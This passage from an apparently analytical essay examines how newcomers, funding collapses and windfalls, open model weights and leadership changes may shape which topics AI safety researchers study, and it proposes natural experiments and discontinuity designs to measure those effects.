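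Competition is the most likely reason Americans moved away. According to Borjas and Doran, an American whose earlier fields perfectly matched the Soviets' published 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008 than one whose fields were unrelated. The average American published 6.8. There was little new money to support the arrivals. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help support Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. Federal funding for university mathematics research fell slightly during the 1990s, after inflation. The case is therefore a clean test of the effect of adding researchers without much new money, but a poor guide to AI safety, where funding has grown along with the number of researchers.

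### Universities that began to admit women

Between 1960 and 1990, 76 American universities that had taught only men began to admit women as regular undergraduates. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2024) used the different dates at which they did so to see whether professors' research topics also changed.

The universities didn't choose at random when to admit women, and the women's movement was growing at the same time. But historians have found that administrators acted mainly because applications and the quality of students were declining. In 1967 Yale's president told alumni that he was less concerned with what Yale could do for women than with "what can women do for Yale". Truffa and Wong also found no link between when a university began admitting women and either the share of women among its researchers or trends in how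 often its student newspaper mentioned women's rights.

They counted a paper as gender-related if its title or abstract contained a word such as "female", "woman" or "mother". Three to six years after the change, women's share of graduates had risen from 7% to about 28%, and the universities were producing 44% more gender-related papers than they otherwise would have. Truffa and Wong (2025) report the same 44% in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. The increase was about 1.8 papers a year at a typical university, which had been producing about four.

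Truffa and Wong found no sign that gender-related research had been growing faster at these universities before they admitted women. The result also held when they added other kinds of university to the comparison, including some that had been coeducational since before 1940. Research spending did not shift towards the departments that did most of the work on gender, so money probably doesn't explain the result.

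Most of the increase came from men. Researchers who had been at these universities before the change, nearly all of them male, went from publishing 0.05 gender-related papers a year to 0.08. In psychology, the growth was mostly in experiments, which often used undergraduates as subjects. The universities also attracted or kept more researchers with an earlier interest in gender.

Truffa and Wong calculate that changes in the faculty's own gender mix account for only 6% of the increase. A typical university gained about two and a half female assistant professors, with no clear change at higher ranks, so we can't infer from the 6% figure that female researchers make little difference to topics.

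The shift in topics was also narrower than the 44% suggests. It came mainly from words in abstracts, while the rise in titles was smaller and could have been due to chance. Truffa and Wong conclude that studies of female subjects or sex differences drove the increase. Across whole universities, the estimate for the share of papers about gender was too imprecise to show an increase.

Existing researchers at these universities moved towards the new undergraduates' concerns, while American mathematicians moved away from the émigrés' fields. One plausible reason is that the émigrés competed with American mathematicians for jobs and journal space, while the undergraduates didn't compete with professors for either. If so, a new group's effect on AI safety would depend partly on whether it competed with existing researchers. An analyst who counted only the newcomers' papers would miss any change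 in what existing researchers worked on.

### Machine-learning researchers after 2023

The largest group of newcomers to AI safety is machine-learning researchers from outside its established organisations. The public dataset of papers from three machine-learning conferences contains 48 safety papers for 2022, 370 for 2024 and 999 for 2026, even though the 2026 count covers only two of the conferences. Among the papers whose text the compilers could check, the number with a link to a known safety organisation or funder grew about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, from 5 to 150, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Missed links are far too few to explain the difference.

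Over the same period, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, and newer topics such as scheming appeared. But the published figures don't divide each year's topics between newcomers and established organisations, so they can't show which group led the change.

Much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies released capable models that anyone could download, and funders increased their grants. These changes could have both attracted new people and made new topics possible or urgent. There is also no obvious comparison group, because almost everyone in the field saw the same models arrive.

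An analyst could improve the comparison by borrowing Borjas and Doran's measure of exposure. Machine-learning researchers' work before 2023 would indicate which safety topics they were best equipped to enter. Someone who had attacked image classifiers, for instance, could easily start red-teaming chatbots. The analyst would then check whether people already in AI safety moved towards or away from the topics that many newcomers were equipped for. This avoids relying on the topics newcomers actually chose, which may reflect which grants were available.

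The arrival of people with red-teaming skills is an imperfect natural experiment, because chatbots made red-teaming more important at the same time. Established safety researchers might have moved towards the topic without any newcomers. There is also little to compare with, since the conferences published only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022.

### The changing intake at MATS

Women rose from about 18% of applicants to the MATS fellowship in winter 2023–24 to 31% in summer 2026. If gender influences which topics people choose, applicants' interests should have changed too. MATS has reported differences between men's and women's interests for two programmes combined, but not how applicants' overall interests changed from one programme to the next.

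Such figures would probably show little. If 10 percentage points fewer women than men want to study mechanistic interpretability, the rise in women's share would lower the overall percentage who want to by only 1.3 points. Among the 1,373 people who gave their gender in summer 2026, chance alone could move that percentage by more than 2 points in either direction.

Applicants for the summer 2024 programme and the mentors interested in it both favoured work to understand existing models, such as interpretability and evaluations, over work on control and oversight, and put theory last. Women were much scarcer among mentors than among applicants, so this similarity is weak evidence that a more gender-balanced intake doesn't necessarily want a different agenda. But applicants tend to know what a programme offers, so people who wanted something else may not have applied.

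MATS's organisers also cut back on interpretability in winter 2024–25, so anyone comparing fellows' research before and after would attribute the effects of that decision to the new applicants. Comparing streams that gained many women with streams that gained few wouldn't avoid the problem, because women may apply to streams whose topics they already like.

### China, Singapore and the government institutes

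ETO finds that China's annual output of AI safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. Singapore ranks seventh for highly cited articles, with 165, though it isn't among the ten countries with the most articles overall. Its highly cited articles average 227 citations each, compared with 235 for American ones and 172 for Chinese ones.

ETO doesn't break these figures down by topic, so they can't show whether research in China or Singapore differs from research in the United States. They also don't show how much of the growth comes from new people. Some researchers may have added safety work to what they already did, and some Chinese researchers may have begun to publish in English, the only language ETO covers.

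With topic labels for each country and year, an analyst could compare places where safety research grew quickly with places where it grew slowly. But researchers in Beijing and California usually differ in their funders and employers as well as nationality, and they often work with different models. The comparison would be more informative for people who moved between countries but kept the same type of job.

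Government institutes are an even harder case. The UK's AI Security Institute was only partly a new group, because some of its staff had worked on AI safety before joining. Joseph Bloom, for example, had worked on interpretability at MATS. The government also set up the institute partly to test advanced models, so its work on evaluations reflects what the government wanted at least as much as what its staff would have chosen.

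The institute also gives grants through its Alignment Project. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the project's backers, along with the philanthropic AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences. If the grantees favour certain topics, that preference could come from the government, the companies, the philanthropists or the grantees themselves.

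### When people and money arrive together

Funding is a confounder in most of these cases, because funders who want more work on a topic often pay new people to do it.

The Astralis Foundation's grants in Asia show how this could happen. According to Manifund, Astralis funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and said in August that it had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026. It doesn't accept unsolicited requests for funding. If researchers in Singapore soon write more about international cooperation, they may be bringing a different outlook, or Astralis may have picked people who would do the work it wanted. A difference-in-differences comparison with another Asian city would measure the combined effect of the people and the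 money.

Astralis probably explains little of the growth ETO recorded, because its account of its spending implies that it started around 2024. The problem is more serious for studies that cover the next few years.

A better natural experiment would need new researchers whom no safety funder had selected. Layoffs elsewhere in the technology industry might provide some, if they pushed engineers into AI safety for reasons unrelated to its agenda. But whoever paid those engineers could still influence their topics. Soviet mathematicians in the United States also needed jobs, but they mostly competed for posts that already existed.

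### Applicants just above and below the line

A fellowship's selection decisions offer a better test than any of these arrivals. Each MATS stream ranks its own finalists. The last person to receive an offer and the first to miss out are probably much alike, and chance may decide which of them gets in. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below such a cutoff. Both groups applied at the same time and saw the same changes in models and funding, so those changes can't explain a later difference between them.

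An analyst would need the rankings of applicants and the interests they stated beforehand, and would survey people just above and just below the admission cutoff about their work a few years later. If people just above the cutoff took up their mentors' topics while people just below kept their original interests, the fellowship must have changed what people study. If both groups mostly kept their original interests, fellows resemble their mentors mainly because mentors choose applicants who already share their interests.

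Several precautions would matter:

- The analyst should compare people by whether they received an offer, including those who declined it. People who accept may differ from people who don't.
- The survey must reach rejected applicants who left AI safety, since a count of papers would miss them.
- Some rejected applicants will join another fellowship, which would make the effect of an offer look smaller than the effect of having any fellowship at all.
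- Mentors might adjust their rankings to get a favourite over the line. If people just above it already had different interests from those just below, the comparison would be unreliable.

The design would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, which combines a mentor, money, contacts and sometimes a route into a frontier lab. Comparing streams led by lab researchers with other streams might suggest how much the labs matter, but lab mentors differ from other mentors in ways besides their employer. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may have firmer plans, or more freedom to ignore a mentor.

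It also wouldn't show that admitting different people changes what the field studies. If an interpretability stream has five places, admitting one finalist instead of another leaves five people working on interpretability. To learn about composition, an analyst could compare streams where the last person admitted was a woman and the next in line was a man with streams where the reverse was true. Chance would largely determine which streams gained a woman. The analyst would then follow the mentor and the other fellows, much as Truffa and Wong followed researchers who were already at their universities. The same method would work for lawyers and engineers.

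The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that 60 people on each side of the line are close enough to compare, and about a quarter of them end up working on a particular topic. One programme could then reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points, while ten programmes of that size together could detect about 7 points. Even with ten programmes, if a third of the people were women, the fellowship's effects on women and men would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be reliably detected. Detecting the influence of one extra woman on the rest of a stream would probably take far more data than MATS has.

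A lottery for the last few places would make the comparison more reliable, since mentors could not favour anyone near the cutoff. MATS could let each stream name the applicants it considers about equally good and draw lots among them. The programme would lose little, because the mentors would have been happy to take any of them.

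## Natural experiments from changes in money, access and leadership

Some events change researchers' funding, leaders or access to models without changing who the researchers are. If the researchers then switch topics, their backgrounds can't explain the change. AI safety has had several such events since 2022, but nobody appears to have measured how any of them affected research topics.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

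FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its philanthropic Future Fund had opened that February and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the collapse left a sizable funding gap in both AI safety and pandemic prevention.

FTX's collapse is useful as a natural experiment because the exchange failed over how it handled customers' money, which had nothing to do with how well interpretability or governance research was going. If funders set the agenda, the topics that the Future Fund supported should have shrunk. Agent foundations and independent interpretability research should also have lost ground to alignment training, because people living on short grants were more exposed than professors or lab staff, and the labs pay for alignment training themselves.

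However, other funders replaced some of the money. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, described in a comment on Open Philanthropy's post how an FTX grant for his salary fell through. Another grantmaker then gave him part of what he needed, and Open Philanthropy paid the rest. If others replace a share *r* of a lost grant *G*, the real loss is

*G* × (1 − *r*),

which in Nanda's case was probably close to zero. Open Philanthropy couldn't rescue everyone, because its own available assets fell by half in the same period before recovering half of the loss. Some researchers may therefore have felt the effects of two shrinking funders at once.

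The best comparison would be between grantees who had received all their money by November 2022 and grantees who were still waiting for it, because the same fund had chosen both groups. Those already paid still faced some risk, since FTX's bankruptcy managers later investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety. The study would measure how each person divided their work among topics from 2021 to 2024. It should count forum posts and preprints, because conferences published so few safety papers before 2023.

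A forum post might reflect a change of topic within months, but a conference paper usually takes a year or more. Most of the effect would therefore appear in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were changing the whole field. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy.

A difference-in-differences comparison removes the effect of chatbots only if they affected both groups equally. Suppose that 60% of the unpaid grantees and 30% of the paid ones already worked on language models. Suppose also that ChatGPT raised red-teaming's share of the work by 25 percentage points among language-model researchers and by 5 points among everyone else. Red-teaming's share would then rise by 17 points in the unpaid group and 11 points in the paid group. The analyst would conclude that losing a grant raised the share by six points, although it had no effect. Comparing only people who had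 done similar work before 2022 would reduce this error, but it would also shrink an already small sample.

### A fund that faded before it closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had made small grants to individuals and new projects since 2017. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF*, a post by one of them, says they had other work they considered more valuable. The grants the writer found most exciting, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, also created legal difficulties for the charity that hosted the fund. The post does not give the failure of a line of research as a reason, so the motive for the closure suits a natural experiment.

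Manifund reports that the LTFF gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. The fund's public database shows only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million. Most of the drop in funding therefore came well before the announcement, so a study comparing research before and after August 2026 would use the wrong cutoff date.

The closure also didn't cut off funding abruptly. The fund had about $3.7 million left and planned to spend roughly $2.8 million of it on existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest was to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds says focuses on technical safety and AI governance. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the successor has a new team and a somewhat different scope, and that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. A later change in topics could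 therefore come from either closure.

Independent and early-stage research should have suffered most, along with policy work that other charities considered too risky. Conference papers would hardly show this effect, because so few acknowledge the LTFF.

Grant renewals would provide a better test. Researchers whose LTFF grants ran out in 2023 could reapply to a fund that was making at least 100 grants a year, but the fund made only 20 in 2025. A study could compare how often researchers whose grants ended in each year changed topics or left the field over the following 18 months. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines public grant records, could be used to identify which researchers found another funder. But the two groups sought money under different conditions, the first in the year after ChatGPT appeared and the second when other funders were expanding. A comparison group of researchers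 with similar interests and longer grants from elsewhere would help separate the effects of these conditions from those of the LTFF's decline.

### When the evaluators change

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round looks like the opposite case, a windfall. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. It recommended about $31 million in its Freedom track, many times what it had expected.

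The track's guiding question is how to avoid concentrations of authority and use AI to strengthen human freedom. If the money went to projects on that question, research on power centralization should grow over the next few years. This would be a useful test, because experts rate the risk highly and machine-learning conferences publish little about it.

But a track is a group of evaluators, not a budget for a topic. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that each specialised track has evaluators who hold a particular value, and that all eligible applications go before every track. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the previous year's figures, which already showed the same pattern:

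| Evaluators | Estimate for 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Estimate for 2026 | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | $6–12 million | $15.0 million | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom track | $2–4 million | $14.0 million | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| Simulated average of all evaluators | no estimate | $3.6 million | no estimate | $10.4 million |

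In 2025, only $1.1 million of the round went to applicants who asked to be considered under freedom alone, and $10.7 million went to applicants who named both freedom and fairness. The Freedom evaluators' largest recommendation was $1.6 million for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. If the evaluators behaved similarly in 2026, much of the $31 million went to general AI safety work. Anyone who had seen the 2025 results could also have expected the track to exceed its estimate, though perhaps not by so much.

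Several other things changed in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor. The round received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, according to a member of the organising team who replied to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by one of the evaluators. The company that runs the process also declined to forward some grants that evaluators had recommended. The company is most likely to do this when it thinks a grant's risks outweigh its benefits, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). A study of the round would have to separate the effects of the evaluators, the new donor, the larger pool of proposals and the company's objections.

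The 2025 round is better evidence of how much the choice of evaluators matters. Three groups considered the same applications for the same donor and recommended very different grants. The Main evaluators recommended $1.4 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, while the Fairness evaluators recommended nothing for it. A responsible-AI lab at Cornell University received $170,000, all on the Fairness evaluators' recommendation. MIRI received 97% of its money from the round on the Freedom evaluators' recommendation.

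These differences can't come from the applicants or the donor's wealth, so they support the view that whoever judges grants affects which topics get funded. They are also the closest thing to a test of whether the makeup of grantmakers matters. But the fund chose the evaluators for their values, so the results don't test the effects of gender, race or class. Evaluators could also read one another's notes, and some may have given a project nothing because they expected a colleague to support it. Their scores from before any discussion would give a better comparison.

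The 2026 grants are too recent to have produced much research. A fair study would compare power-centralization research by funded applicants with research by narrowly rejected applicants, probably in 2027 and 2028. It would also need to track grants from other funders. An anonymous grantee told commenters on Open Philanthropy's post that after their project received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, Open Philanthropy reduced its own planned grant by the same amount. When that happens, the new money pays for whatever the other funder does with its savings, which may be work on another topic.

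A future crash in AI companies' value could be a larger shock and harder to interpret. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of safety money to AI companies' stock-market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like frontier-lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would reduce grants and lab jobs together, and we couldn't tell which of the two had changed research topics. Grantees of the Astralis Foundation might serve as a comparison group, because the foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. A severe crash would probably hurt its donors too, though.

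### Models that anyone can download

Changes in access test the influence of labs more directly than changes in money do. Three model releases each gave outsiders access that only labs had had before. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a capable language model, and in July it let almost anyone download its successor, Llama 2. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length.

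If lack of access had been holding outsiders back, they should have moved into work that needs both a capable model and its weights. Examples include training a model to deceive and then looking for traces of the deception inside it, and testing how easily someone can retrain a model to drop its refusals. Interpretability as a whole is a poor outcome to measure, because researchers had been able to study GPT-2 since 2019. Red-teaming through prompts is also a poor one, because it doesn't require the weights.

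CSET's comparison of publications that used open and closed models shows what people can do with model weights, but not whether releasing weights changed which safety topics they chose. The paper counts are only weak evidence on that question. Open weights may have helped interpretability and monitoring research grow, but they clearly didn't make it more dominant, since its share of safety papers fell as open models improved.

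Labs could provide the comparison group because they already had weights for their own models. The outcome would be the proportion of language-model safety papers whose experiments needed the weights of a capable model. Counting only language-model papers removes much of the increase caused by general enthusiasm for chatbots. In an invented example, the proportion rises from 30% to 50% among university papers and from 60% to 65% among lab papers, so the estimated effect of the release is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

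Results should start to appear as preprints within six months and at conferences after about a year. Repeating the comparison for several releases would make coincidence a less likely explanation. Even then, universities might have bought more computing power in the same years, and red-teaming with prompts might have become harder to publish once many people had done it. The comparison would also miss labs' unpublished work.

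Releasing a model's weights ends the labs' monopoly on certain experiments but also makes those experiments easier, so a release alone can't show whether dependence on labs or tractability shaped what researchers studied. The topics outsiders study afterwards are better evidence. If they take up subjects that labs have reason to avoid, such as models' ability to manipulate users, the labs' control of access probably mattered. If they mostly repeat the labs' research on smaller models, lack of access wasn't what kept them from other topics.

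### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The best evidence on leadership comes from biology. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. It counts the papers published in each subfield before and after the death. The timing of a premature death seldom depends on how a subfield is doing, so these deaths are close to an ideal natural experiment.

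After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average, according to Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. The additional papers often came from newcomers to the subfield. These papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. They also found that intellectual, social and financial barriers could keep people out even after the leader died, and that newcomers entered only the subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas. A founder's friends may therefore preserve an agenda after the founder has gone, especially if they also control money and publication.

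This is good evidence that prominent individuals affect who works in a field and which ideas they use. It is weaker evidence that they affect which topics the field studies, because the newcomers often applied ideas from elsewhere to the same mainstream questions. If the same were true of AI safety, the loss of a founder might bring new approaches to misalignment but no more research on discrimination or unemployment.

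An effect of this size would also be too small to detect in the smaller safety topics. The three machine-learning conferences published only 27 papers on agent foundations in total, so a rise of 8.6% would add about two papers, while chance alone could easily add or remove five.

### Three AI safety groups

Most of AI safety's early thinkers are alive and still publishing, so the nearest equivalents to losing one are cases where an institution closed or changed course. Three such cases differ in how sudden the change was and what caused it.

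The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had stopped FHI from hiring or raising money in 2020, and many of the staff had left by the time it closed. The freeze is a better starting point for a study than the closure, because it came two years before ChatGPT and resulted from a dispute over administration.

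FHI closed, but its people and ideas remained. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, had become independent in 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for it in 2025. The same round recommended $60,000 for Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. If abstract research on existential risk depended on FHI, it should have declined after the closure, but it could instead have moved to other organisations.

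MIRI admitted in 2020 that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its agent-foundations researchers left that year to continue independently, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concluded that such work was unlikely to succeed in time.

The effects of tractability and founder influence are hard to separate in this change, because the founders acted on their view of how tractable the research was. The change is a better test of deference, since people who studied agent foundations because Yudkowsky did should have stopped when he lost faith in it, while those with their own reasons should have carried on. At least some did carry on. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for a programme led by Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher,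 and $244,000 for two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network. These grants show that the topic survived without the backing of MIRI's leaders, but not how many people abandoned it.

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. If the team's leaders and computing power had sustained research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, that research should have declined there after May 2024.

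For each of these events, a study might look like this:

| Event | Comparison group | Outcome | Likely delay | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's hiring freeze, 2020 | Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Topics of FHI's former staff, and outsiders' work on existential risk | Two to four years, because philosophy journals are slow | Staff chose when to leave, and chatbots arrived during the delay |
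| MIRI's change of strategy, 2024 | Theorists with no previous link to MIRI | Share of each person's work on agent foundations | About a year for forum posts, longer for major theorems | Progress in language models, which also influenced MIRI |
| End of the Superalignment team, 2024 | Safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Topics of former members, wherever they went | Six months to two years | Stronger models and commercial pressure, which may have affected each lab differently |

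The comparison groups are imperfect because researchers at all these places read one another's work and sometimes hire one another. Leike joined Anthropic, so the end of OpenAI's team also changed its comparison group. A count by institution could show scalable oversight research falling at OpenAI and rising at Anthropic even if the same people were doing the same work.

Tracking the individual researchers would avoid that mistake. Leike said he would continue with scalable oversight and related work at Anthropic, which suggests that his topic depended more on him than on his employer. But he moved from one frontier lab to another, and both had reason to want such research. Former members who went to universities or nonprofits would be more informative, because they left behind the lab's computing power and commercial interests. Delaney and colleagues' count of lab papers stops in July 2024,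 two months after the team ended, so it could serve as a baseline for such a study but can't show what happened next.
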